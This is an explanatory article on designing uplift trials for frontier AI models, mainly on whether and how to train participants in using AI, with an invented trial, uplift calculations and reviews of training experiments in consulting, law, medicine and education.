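# Teaching participants to use AI models before uplift trials

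## What an uplift trial measures and why user skill affects it

An uplift trial is an experiment that compares people who have access to an AI model with similar people who do not, to learn how much the model improves their performance at a task. The difference in performance is called uplift. In AI safety, the task usually stands in for part of something dangerous, such as growing a virus or breaking into a computer network. Because uplift can be zero or negative, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual name, "human uplift study", a misnomer. (RCT is short for randomised controlled trial, an experiment that assigns people to groups by chance.) Organisations also use the idea of uplift differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human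 performance from AI access as uplift, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) means help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used the idea for changes from one version of a model to the next.

Developers can test for dangerous abilities more quickly than an uplift trial allows by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that the model completes alone, or red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful output from the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, puts controlled studies in a separate class because they compare what people achieve with the model and with other tools, such as internet search. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that a red-team exercise ends once harmful content appears, so it doesn't test whether a user could do anything with that content.

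Developers, governments and independent research groups all run uplift trials. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation* describes an early trial with 100 participants, which the company offered as a possible "tripwire" for further testing. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a trial of hacking tasks, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) covers a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Trials last from hours to months. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), participants had up to 13 hours for the longest computer-based problems. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-week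 laboratory trial at the research organisation Active Site, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

These trials mostly inform decisions about whether to release a model and what safeguards to put around it. OpenAI, for instance, has undertaken to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, meaning help beyond what they could get elsewhere. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) say in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the findings of their trial at Amazon informed the company's choices about safeguards and deployment. There are also legal requirements. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU AI Act mandates evaluations of frontier models and that state laws in California and New York require developers to report safety evaluations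 publicly.

Trials are also slow and expensive. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, according to a post by one of its organisers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nobody is likely to repeat a trial that size just because the participants used the model badly. Yet *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes it as common for people who rely on such studies to make judgement calls without a clear idea of where the findings stop applying.

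### An invented trial, from recruitment to result

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a new model would help an untrained person with the kind of laboratory work that a biological attack would require. Its staff cannot ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they ask them instead to put a gene for a glowing protein into a harmless bacterium, an exercise that some schools use in biology lessons. Each participant gets a bench, access to a stockroom and ten afternoons. The outcome measure is whether the participant has a plate of glowing colonies by the end of the tenth afternoon. The staff write this measure down before anyone starts, so that they cannot later pick one that makes the model look better or worse.

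They recruit 200 adults with almost no laboratory experience and give them all a safety course. A computer then randomly assigns 100 people to each of two groups, or arms. The control arm gets the ordinary internet with AI tools blocked, and the AI arm gets the same internet plus the model. At the end, graders examine the plates without knowing which arm each one came from. Hong and colleagues used much the same design, including the blocked AI tools and blind grading.

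Random assignment lets staff attribute a difference in results to the model rather than to the people who had it. If people could pick their own arm, the keen AI users would pick the model, and they might also be younger, more patient or better at following instructions. Random assignment spreads those traits evenly between the arms on average, including traits that nobody thought to measure. Staff can't draw the same conclusion if control participants secretly use AI at home, or if the developer updates the model for some participants and not others. Even a trial with neither problem describes only what *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls one configuration, which is a particular group of people using a particular model on a particular task.

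Say that 30 people in the control arm succeed and 45 in the AI arm. There are two common ways to express the uplift:

- As a difference: 45% − 30% = 15 percentage points. Of every 100 people who try, 15 more succeed.
- As a ratio: 45% ÷ 30% = 1.5. Success is one and a half times as common.

The ratio and the difference can rank the same two results in opposite orders. A rise from 2% to 4% is a ratio of 2 but a difference of 2 percentage points, while a rise from 60% to 75% is a ratio of 1.25 but a difference of 15 points. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units, so it can be compared across very different tasks. When nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. But one success against none gives the same infinite ratio as fifty against none, so it makes sense to report the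 difference as well.

Chance also affects the results. With 100 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from about 2 to 28 percentage points for the difference and from about 1.04 to 2.2 for the ratio.

### The AI arm tests a model and a user together

The 15 points depend on the participants as well as the model, because the participants decide what to type, what to believe and what to do next. As the METR post also points out, the result of such a trial reflects both the most that the model can do and how well the participants use it.

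The same 15-point gain could arise in different ways. The model might have raised everyone's chance of success from 30% to 45%. Or half of the AI arm might have used it well and gone from 30% to 60%, while the other half got nothing from it and stayed at 30%. Both cases produce 45 successes. In the second case, though, a lack of skill held the result down, and a motivated actor (someone who wants to cause harm and will spend their own time learning to use AI for it) could acquire that skill.

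Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. For a benchmark, engineers do this by adjusting prompts and tools, sometimes for weeks. In an uplift trial, the participants do most of it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a condition in which the AI does the task alone, which helps separate the model's contribution to a result from that of the collaboration. A language model cannot do physical steps such as pipetting by itself, so a laboratory trial can use this condition only for steps done on a computer.

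Using a model well involves framing requests, supplying context, following up and checking answers. Suppose a participant in the invented trial finds her plate blank on the fourth afternoon. If she is inexperienced, she might type "why didn't it work?" and get a page of general causes. A more practised user says what she is trying to make, what she did and what sort of answer would help. She supplies the stockroom list, the times and temperatures from her notebook and, if she knows that the model accepts images, a photograph of the plate. When the model lists five possible causes, she asks which of them fits the photograph and what quick test would tell them apart, and she comes back the next day with the result. She also checks answers, perhaps by comparing a suggested temperature with the supplier's instructions or by asking the question again in a fresh conversation.

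If the trial offers several models, she also has to choose among them, and she may use one to check another. Finally, she may delegate to an agent, a model that does a multi-step task by itself using tools such as a web browser. She could have it read the manuals for everything in the stockroom and draft a protocol, but she would need to brief it clearly and read its output carefully.

These skills are hard to separate from knowledge of the subject. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the grounding in biology to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to think of the next question. A tutorial can teach participants to check answers, but teaching them what a healthy culture plate looks like would mean teaching biology. The user is also not responsible for every failure in the AI arm. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed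 participants' conversations with the models and pointed to the models' own mistakes as well as poor prompts. Better prompting avoids only some of these mistakes.

Still, the people who run these trials take user skill seriously. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, one of whom worked at an AI company and expected little uplift in a complete novice who had never used generative AI. This practitioner thought the same person might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it.

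### Forms of onboarding

Onboarding is everything study staff do before the measured task to prepare participants to use the model. Coaching is help from study staff that adapts to the participant or the task, such as suggested prompts or corrections while they work. The options range from no preparation to a staff member sitting with the participant as they work, and a trial can combine several.

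| Preparation | What participants get | In the invented trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | A login | They open the model for the first time on the first afternoon |
| Orientation | A tour of the interface | Ten minutes on how to upload a photograph and switch models |
| Written guide | General advice to keep at hand | Two pages on framing requests and checking answers |
| Tutorial | A lesson with worked examples | An hour on how to diagnose a faulty bicycle with the model |
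| Practice | Unscored tasks, with the same feedback for everyone | Working out from a photograph why a loaf failed to rise |
| Coaching | Help that adapts to the person or the task | A staff member reads the chat about the blank plate and suggests a better prompt |

Staff may add a proficiency check, a short test, given before the measured task, of whether a participant can use the model competently.

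The largest step in the table is from practice to coaching. Every participant can receive an identical tutorial, and another team can repeat it later, but a coach's help depends on the coach and their knowledge of the task. A coach who knows why the plate is blank may steer the participant towards the answer without meaning to. The AI arm then measures the coach as well as the model and the user. A sheet of ready-made prompts for the glowing-bacteria task raises the same problem, even if everyone gets the same sheet, because someone who understood the task had to write it.

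A reader who knows only that participants "had access to" a model cannot tell which of these versions the trial tested. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* therefore calls for reports to describe participants' training or experience with the model. Aguirre and colleagues use "onboarding" in a different sense, to mean the early help a model gives a novice in starting a task.

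Laboratory safety training and teaching in the subject itself can both look like onboarding. Safety training teaches people to handle waste and avoid hurting themselves, and everyone who enters the laboratory needs it, whichever arm they are in. Teaching the subject, here how to get a gene into a bacterium, would change what people can do without a model and so shift the trial's baseline. Hong and colleagues gave participants biosafety training and a separate four-hour introduction to using language models, which contained no examples from the study's tasks. They gave no instruction in the laboratory techniques or equipment. An AI tutorial can also teach the subject by accident. If its worked example were a blank bacterial plate instead of a bicycle, participants would learn some microbiology along with the prompting. This is domain leakage, meaning that participants pick up knowledge about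 the measured task from the AI training itself. If only the AI arm took the tutorial, the effect of that knowledge would show up as uplift.

Preparing participants too little or too much can distort a trial's results. An unprepared participant may miss help that a determined person would find, by never sending the photograph or by giving up after one vague answer, and the trial then understates what the model could do for that person. A coached participant may receive help that no real actor would have, since people planning an attack do not normally have a specialist guiding them, and the trial then overstates the model's effect. The right amount of preparation depends on the target user, the real-world person whose uplift the designers want to estimate, and on the date they have in mind. Another practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies often fail to separate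 how well people use AI for a task now from how well they would do a few years after a model's launch, once they had become much better at using AI. Untrained participants with today's habits can provide evidence about present use, but they are poor evidence about users with years more practice.

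## Deciding whose skill with AI the trial should represent

A two-hour tutorial could be too much for a trial about what the public would do with a model next week, and far too little for a trial about someone who has practised for half a year. Designers therefore need to specify the target user's skill with AI and knowledge of the subject before they write any training material. AI skill is easy to forget because "novice" usually means a novice in biology or hacking. Such a novice may still have experience with AI. Scale Labs, which helped to run the trial of computer-based biology problems that Zhang reported, notes that some of its non-experts had experience of evaluating language models and of prompt engineering.

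### Uplift at different levels of skill

Let *s* stand for a person's skill with AI. Uplift at that level of skill is then

U(s) = success rate with AI at skill s − success rate without AI

where both rates are for people with the same knowledge of the subject.

In the invented trial with the glowing bacteria, the 15-point gain could have come from a skilled half of the AI arm rising from 30% to 60% while the other half stayed at 30%. If so, U(skilled) is 30 percentage points and U(unskilled) is 0. The trial's result is the average of the two, weighted by how many people of each kind happened to volunteer:

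(0.5 × 30) + (0.5 × 0) = 15 points

No participant in this version has an uplift of 15 points. If the institute had advertised in a computer science department and 80% of its volunteers had been skilled, the same model and task would have produced an uplift of 24 points. (This assumes that people who are good with AI do no better than others without it, which may not be true of computer scientists.)

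In reality, skill has more than two levels and comes in more than one kind. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says that malicious actors may differ in their technical ability to elicit good performance, in the subject expertise they need to write prompts and assess answers, and in their access to computing power. U(s) holds subject knowledge fixed, so *s* mostly covers technical ability, and designers have to specify expertise and computing power separately.

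U(s) is also specific to one model. People move along a model's curve as they get better at using it, and each new model has its own curve. A trial therefore measures one model at one time. Active Site, the research organisation that ran the eight-week laboratory trial, calls its result a "snapshot" of mid-2025 in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and mentions growing user familiarity alongside improving models.

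### Three target users

| Target user | What the trial estimates | Onboarding |
|---|---|---|
| A typical person today | What people would get from the model if it came out now | A short orientation at most, with recruits whose AI skill matches the public's |
| A motivated actor after months of practice | What a determined person would get after learning to use the model | A tutorial, practice and a proficiency check, or recruits who already have months of experience |
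| The most that any user could obtain | The ceiling for someone with a given knowledge of the subject | Highly skilled users, with coaching, prepared prompts and custom tools |

If the trial is meant to represent a typical person today, getting the skill level right depends mainly on recruitment. People who volunteer for an AI study may well be keener on AI than the public, so staff should measure their skill and correct for the difference by selecting or weighting participants. Teaching them would make the mismatch worse. The exception is ten minutes of orientation to an interface that staff built for the trial, which removes a handicap that ordinary users would never face.

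The motivated actor is harder to reproduce. Someone who used a model for an hour a day over six months would get about 180 hours of practice, whereas Hong and colleagues' introduction for participants lasted four hours. Staff can narrow the gap by recruiting people who already use AI heavily but know nothing about the subject. Those recruits probably also differ from other people in ways such as education, so the control arm needs the same kind of person. Any teaching should cover only what an actor could learn alone from public guides and trial and error, because the actor has no study staff to ask.

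Coaching is legitimate when the aim is to find the most that any user could gain from AI. The coach should know a lot about AI and, ideally, nothing about the task, because otherwise the result will also reflect the coach's knowledge of biology. Such a trial is most informative when it finds little uplift. If well-coached users with custom tools gain almost nothing, users who are less skilled with AI but have the same subject knowledge are unlikely to gain much either. A large uplift is harder to interpret because it may apply to only a handful of people in the world.

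Typical users could be getting much less from a model than it can provide. According to UK AISI, research on elicitation has found improvements comparable to training with five to twenty times as much computing power. But that estimate concerns what evaluators can get out of a model, and a novice in a laboratory may be unable to turn a better answer into a better experiment.

### What practitioners report about AI skill

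The fullest account of how trial designers think about this problem comes from RAND-led interviews by Paskov and colleagues. In July and August 2025 the team approached 53 people with experience of running uplift studies, and 16 agreed to be interviewed. Seven worked at independent research institutions, six at universities, and one each at a government body, an AI company and another type of organisation. Interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes, and two researchers independently coded each transcript for themes. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, which had a median of 110 participants, and seven of the studies examined worst-case misuse. The interviews are good evidence of what worries people who run trials, but they can't show how much AI skill matters, because the interviewees gave opinions rather than measurements.

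The team drew nine challenges from the interviews. One is that participants' "AI literacy", or proficiency with AI, varies between people and changes over time. The team also rated how well existing methods for randomised trials handle each challenge. It judged that similar problems to the literacy one had arisen in trials in other fields, but that the standard remedies were inadequate here.

Differences in AI literacy can cause two problems. If participants are more or less skilled than the people the trial is about, the result may not apply to those people. And if skill differs between the trial's arms, it can obscure the effect of the AI. Random assignment prevents this second problem on average, but not in every trial. Suppose a trial of the median size, 110 people, has equal numbers of skilled and unskilled participants and randomly assigns 55 people to the AI arm. That arm will usually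 include between 22 and 33 skilled people. If the uplift is 30 points for skilled participants and 0 for unskilled ones, the expected result ranges from 12 to 18 points, depending on who was assigned to each arm.

Expert L, the paper's interviewee from the AI company, expected little uplift in a complete novice until that person had spent months learning to use AI. In the notation above, U(s) would be close to zero for the least skilled users and rise with practice. This prediction is plausible, but it comes from one person, who gave no figure for how much uplift would rise.

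Expert A, from an independent research institution, complained that studies confuse how well people use a model now with how well they would use it a few years after its launch. People who make safety decisions often want to know the second. Because *s* differs between the two cases even though the model is the same, a number that is correct for today's users can be wrong for the decision, even if the trial ran perfectly. Expert D added that repeating a study with the same group six months later would not give a clean comparison, because the participants would have become more familiar with language models in the meantime.

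Interviewees reported four remedies, which the paper lists without recommending any one of them:

- **Filtering.** Staff test applicants' proficiency and admit only those at the right level. This gets closest to a practised user without any teaching, but it shrinks the pool and may select for traits other than AI skill.
- **Stratifying.** Staff sort participants by experience and then randomise within each group. In the example above, the AI arm would get 27 or 28 skilled people every time. The trial still represents whoever volunteered.
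- **Introductory training.** Staff teach everyone, or everyone in the AI arm, to use the model. Only this remedy changes what a given participant can do.
- **Statistical adjustment.** Analysts account for skill after the trial. If they know U(s) for skilled and unskilled people, they can recalculate the average for a population with a different mix.

Adjustment can't supply a value of U(s) for a kind of user the trial didn't include. If nobody in the AI arm has more than a few weeks' experience, an estimate for someone with six months is an extrapolation.

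### Testing people as they come, or training them first

The argument for giving participants access to the model without training is that the result describes people with the skills they already have. After a tutorial, their skill partly reflects decisions by the study staff. A two-hour course and a two-day course might produce different uplifts for the same model, and a developer that wanted a low number could choose the shorter one. Training also makes it harder to tell what caused the result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses this case as an example of a confounded study, because if the treatment group gets AI plus dedicated training, its gains could come from the AI, the training or the combination.

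Staff who don't train participants still influence how skilled they are, through recruitment. Paskov and colleagues found that the studies mostly used convenience samples, recruited through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach. A trial that advertises on a university mailing list will test the AI skills of the people on that list, and there's no particular reason to expect their skills to match the public's, let alone an attacker's. Whether training confounds the results depends on what the designers want to know. It does if they want to measure the effect of access alone. If they want to know what AI adds for someone who can use it, competence is part of what they are testing, and they need to say so and keep knowledge of the task out of the lessons.

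The main argument for training is that it makes up for some of the effort volunteers may lack the motivation to make. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers studying malicious use can't recruit the people they most want to study and have to use students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives and incentives differ. A volunteer may have little reason to spend evenings learning to prompt a model, while a person planning an attack has a strong one. The consequences of error also favor training. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that research on malicious use should focus on the worst case for determined bad actors, not the average gain for typical users, and that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. If Expert L is right about the shape of U(s), trials with untrained volunteers will tend to overlook dangerous models.

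The best argument against training participants is that a short course doesn't turn a volunteer into a motivated actor. After four hours of lessons, a participant may have more skill than the public but much less than someone with 180 hours of practice. The trial then measures a level of skill that nobody meant to study, and readers may assume from the word "trained" that the results apply to determined attackers. An accurate figure for present users could be more useful than a mislabelled one for future users. Some real attackers may also be too impatient or careless to practise for months.

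This reply is a good reason to label results carefully and look for experienced recruits, but not to skip training. If short courses improve performance at all, an untrained volunteer is even further from the practised attacker than a trained one. For a trial that will inform a decision about releasing a model, the motivated actor's skill seems the better one to represent. Trials that take people with whatever AI skill they already have are better suited to other purposes, such as tracking what the public can currently do with available models.

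A large enough trial could answer both of Expert A's questions. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that studies specify participants' familiarity or training with the model in advance and, where possible, vary it deliberately. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a rule of thumb that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing for the effect itself, so the invented trial would need about 800 participants instead of 200.

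### What official and industry guidance requires

The closest thing to an official rule is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act. The chapter covers the most advanced models. It commits signatories to minimising the risk of under-elicitation, which means getting less from a model than it is capable of. They must at least match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in the risk scenario they are evaluating, and must also match the context in which they expect people to use the model, including its tools.

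For an uplift trial, this suggests representing the motivated actor. If a developer's scenario involves an attacker who has practised for months, untrained volunteers would not match that attacker's abilities. The demand for "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation goes further, towards the ceiling. Yet the chapter's examples of elicitation are mostly things that engineers do to a model or its surroundings, such as fine-tuning it (training it further), giving it tools, or letting it use more computing power on each answer. Prompt engineering is the only example that an ordinary participant could easily practise. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight AI companies' reported practices with the provision, gives the same kinds of example. The chapter describes suitable qualifications for the people who run evaluations,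 such as a PhD or three years' relevant work, but not for the people who take part in them.

Industry guidance has a similar gap. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) advises developers to base their elicitation effort on what relevant adversaries would realistically achieve with their resources, and to distinguish easily fixed problems, such as poor prompting, from real limits on what a model can do. It also recommends leaving some margin for improvement, since better prompts and tools may appear within months of a release. This advice is consistent with choosing participants who are practised AI users, and the margin partly answers Expert A. But it appears in a section on testing models for particular dangerous skills. The section on simulating whole attacks, which covers trials comparing novices with and without AI, asks for control groups, adequate samples and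 consistent procedures, but doesn't specify how skilled participants should be with AI.

Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends that developers test both intended use and deliberate misuse, by actors ranging from non-expert individuals to well-resourced groups. No single value of *s* could represent that range, so a developer that followed the advice literally would need several trials, or one trial with several levels of skill.

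Nine countries and the EU have also produced joint guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Their document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, leaves uplift studies out of its scope and refers readers to earlier suggestions from RAND. But its principle that elicitation should suit the purpose of an evaluation applies to uplift studies too. An evaluator who wants the upper limit of a model's ability may need to keep refining prompts, while one who wants typical performance should make sure that the test reflects ordinary use.

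The most specific advice on participants comes from outside government and the AI companies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tells researchers to define their population by AI literacy as well as subject expertise, justify the choice, and report how closely the people they recruited match it. It also advises measuring literacy before assigning anyone to an arm and, in trials with fewer than 500 people, randomising within groups of similar participants. The reason given is that literacy and subject expertise will probably influence the effect of AI more than anything else about the participants. The paper's only advice on training is the warning against bundling lessons with AI access. It acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following its guidelines improves research.

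None of these documents specifies how many hours of training participants should get, what it should cover or how proficient they should be. A developer could follow them and give no tutorial, or one lasting two days. Under the EU code, however, a developer that skips training would still need other evidence that its participants can use the model as well as the attackers in its scenario can, such as records of their previous experience or their scores on a proficiency check.

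## Whether short AI training changes performance: the experimental evidence

Trial designers could save time by leaving out a short course if it made no difference to what people could do with a model. Most of the evidence comes from business, law, medicine and education, where researchers have taught people to use a model and then measured their work. In the most useful experiments, the researchers chose at random who got the training.

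### Consultants with and without a prompting overview

The best-known experiment, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 of the firm's consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus an overview of prompt engineering. The overview included videos and documents that explained, with examples, how to use the model effectively. The consultants' performance could affect their bonuses, so they had more reason to try hard than most study volunteers.

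About half of them (385 people) worked through 18 tasks on inventing and marketing a new shoe. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work well from simple prompts. On a scale of 1 to 10, graders gave the consultants without AI an average of 4.38, those with GPT-4 alone 5.68, and those who also had the overview 5.86. GPT-4 alone thus raised the average by 1.30 points, and the overview added another 0.18. The extra gain is small but probably real, since a gap at least this large would turn up about 1.4% of the time if the overview did nothing (p = 0.014). Trained consultants also completed slightly more of the tasks (93% against 91%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

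The other 373 consultants got a business case with one right answer, designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted everything in. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the conclusion. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the case right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the overview.

Both AI groups clearly did worse than the consultants without AI. It's less certain that the trained group did worse than the untrained one, since the p-values for that comparison are between 0.08 and 0.10, and a simple 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 point in the trained group's favour to about 22 points against it. Still, the time each group took is weak evidence of a real effect. Trained consultants averaged 26 minutes on the case, compared with 31 for untrained users of GPT-4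 and 38 for people without AI. Graders who didn't know the right answer also rated the trained group's recommendations as slightly more coherent. The overview may have made people quicker to accept an answer and better at presenting it, whether or not it was right.

The sizes of these effects are out of date, because the consultants used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new model can make it possible to do a task that an old one could not handle. But there is no obvious reason why the basic pattern would have disappeared: the same training helps when the model is right and may hurt when it is wrong.

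### Later tests with law and engineering students

Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, used the same three-group design with 164 law students, who took an exam on spotting legal issues. One group had no AI, one could choose to use a language model, and one had that option plus about ten minutes of training. The trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than the untrained ones (p = 0.027), or roughly a third of a letter grade. Access without training didn't improve scores, and those students wrote shorter answers than the students who had no AI. An uplift trial with only untrained users would have shown no benefit from the model.

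Only 26% of the law students with untrained access used the model, compared with 41% of those who had the training. Chen and Bao estimate that the training worked mainly by getting more students to use the model, not by making existing users better at it, but their confidence intervals are wide. Extra use may not explain all of the 0.27-point gain in grades. Use rose by 15 percentage points, so if nothing else had changed, the model would have had to add 0.27 ÷ 0.15 = 1.8 grade points where students newly used it. That is about two letter grades, which seems like a lot. Some of the gain may have come from better use of the model, and some from luck.

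The consultants' overview couldn't have had this effect, because 97.6% of the people offered GPT-4 used it at least once. To predict a tutorial's effect, designers should therefore estimate how many participants wouldn't use the model without one.

Longer training doesn't guarantee a larger measured effect. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (Tran, Marwan and Price, 2026) compared a 45-minute prompting lesson with an ordinary programming lesson of the same length. The 55 engineering students had to work out a rule from examples of inputs and outputs, then describe it well enough for a model to write working code. The prompting lesson provided a template to fill in with the input, the output, how to turn the input into the output, and an example. Scores rose by 10.8 percentage points after the prompting lesson and by 1.1 after the ordinary one. The difference was less than one problem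 on an eight-problem test and was not statistically significant.

This result is fairly disappointing, because the practice problems closely resembled the test. But the experiment was small, and it assigned whole sessions of about four students to one lesson or the other, which makes the estimate less precise than assigning students individually would. It could have missed a useful effect. The results were clearer for students' confidence in their own prompting, which rose by 35.4 points after the prompting lesson and by 21.9 points even among students who did not have that lesson.

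*Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors* randomly assigned doctors to two groups. One group had five minutes of training on ChatGPT and then used it, while the other had five minutes of training on searching the medical literature and then used internet search. Because the groups had different tools as well as different training, the comparison can't separate the effect of the ChatGPT lesson from the effect of having ChatGPT.

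### Physicians with no training and with 20 hours of it

Two trials of physicians seem at first to support longer courses. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found almost no benefit from giving doctors in the United States a model without teaching them to prompt it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a large benefit in a trial in Pakistan, where every doctor took a course before random assignment. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), specified at least ten hours on using ChatGPT, prompt engineering and evaluating output. According to LUMS, a Pakistani university whose staff worked on the trial, the doctors completed 20 hours, including training in how to recognise the AI's mistakes.

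| | United States | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 50 | 58 |
| Dates | November to December 2023 | December 2024 to May 2025 |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Training | None | 20 hours, in both arms |
| Time for up to six cases | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score with the model | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Score without it | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| Adjusted difference (95% interval) | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) |
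| Model alone | 92% (median) | 11.5 points above doctors who used it |

It would be easy to conclude that 20 hours of training turned 2 points of uplift into 27.5. But the trained doctors in Pakistan scored slightly *lower* with the model than the untrained doctors in the United States. The gap between the trials comes from the doctors who had no model:

- Score with the model: 71.4 − 76 = −4.6 points
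- Score without the model: 42.6 − 74 = −31.4 points
- Difference in uplift: −4.6 − (−31.4) = 26.8 points

So nearly all the extra uplift could reflect a weaker baseline, which leaves more room for a model to help. This calculation is rough, because one trial reports medians and the other means, and because it uses unadjusted scores. The trials also differed in their doctors, graders, models and time limits, any of which could have changed the scores in either arm.

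The Pakistani trial wouldn't be a test of training even if all of those matched perfectly, because both arms took the course. It estimates U(s), the uplift at a given level of skill, only for trained doctors. To measure the effect of the course, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to take it or not, then have both groups work on the same cases with the same model.

Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting might have helped the doctors in their trial, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that nobody tested this. In the trial, doctors who used language models more than once a month gained 5 points from access (confidence interval −7 to 16), while those who used them less often lost half a point (−8 to 7). The difference is in the direction one would expect if practice mattered, but it is weak evidence because the intervals overlap almost completely.

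The scores for the model alone give more reason to doubt that a course will bring users up to the model's level. In the United States, the researchers revised their prompt repeatedly before running the model by itself, so poor prompting could explain part of the doctors' shortfall. But the doctors in Pakistan trailed the model by 11.5 points even after 20 hours of training. They may have written poor prompts and also rejected good advice, and a lesson on prompting would not stop them from rejecting good advice.

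### Training that raises literacy scores

Some trials measure what people know about AI after a tutorial instead of what they can do with it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model. Participants predict the next word, imitate sample answers, and choose between two replies according to what a reward system prefers, roughly following the stages of training a real model. In December 2025 the researchers randomly assigned participants to the tutorial or to an 11-minute video about the history of AI, and analysed results from 274 people.

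The LLMimic tutorial raised scores on a ten-item questionnaire from 51.44 to 55.22 out of 70, a little over half a standard deviation. But participants rated their own AI literacy, so the scores may partly reflect confidence. Participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated cause, or choose a particular hotel. Those who had done the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded (p = 0.045).

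That second result goes beyond self-report, unlike the results of many literacy studies. But it is hard to attribute to general knowledge of AI, because Fan and colleagues included examples of persuasion and manipulation in the tutorial. In an uplift trial, this would be domain leakage. The experiment also didn't test whether participants could get useful work out of a chatbot, which is a different skill from resisting one.

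It is doubtful that AI literacy scores predict performance at all. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes a robotics course for the US Navy that taught AI skills and tried two general multiple-choice tests of AI knowledge. Quizzes after each unit suggested that trainees learned the material, but their scores on the general tests didn't rise significantly. The revised test also didn't broadly predict how well people did in a competition with practical tasks, such as collecting and labelling images for a recognition system.

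Scores on a set of questions about realistic scenarios correlated more strongly with two of the practical tasks (0.70 and 0.61) than scores on the general test did (0.24 and 0.43). One question described a system for predicting landing-gear failures and asked what would happen if engineers' reports were vague. But the analysis included only ten people, so a correlation of 0.61 is compatible with anything from about zero to 0.9. The tasks also had little to do with chatting to a language model, since the course left out its unit on language technologies. The result is a reason to distrust general knowledge tests as proficiency checks, but only weak evidence that scenario questions would be good ones. Watching people do a small task with the actual model seems safer than either.

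### Better requests, better checking and more trust

A tutorial might help people ask for what they need, help them catch wrong answers, or make them trust the model more. Most experiments measure only the combined result, which is a problem because one of these effects can raise performance while another lowers it.

Prompts are the easiest thing to improve, at least as measured by scores. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), 13 of 15 software developers wrote higher-scoring prompts after using an automated tutor. But the prompts were scored by a language model with the same set-up as the tutor's own evaluator, so the developers may have learned to write what that evaluator rates highly, and the scores don't show whether they got better code. The same experiment found almost no correlation (0.11) between years of programming and initial prompt quality, which would suggest that prompting is a separate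 skill from programming, but 15 people are too few to settle that.

Better prompts don't reliably lead to better work. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) grouped programming students by how they prompted and found no significant differences in task performance between the groups, though students who wrote good prompts in order to understand the material learned more from the session. In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) tested three models on 36 clinical cases without human users. Engineered prompts helped the models choose diagnostic tests, the task they had originally done worst on, but the effects on other tasks were mixed and sometimes harmful. A tutorial built around prompt formulas may therefore add little on tasks that a model already does well from a plain request.

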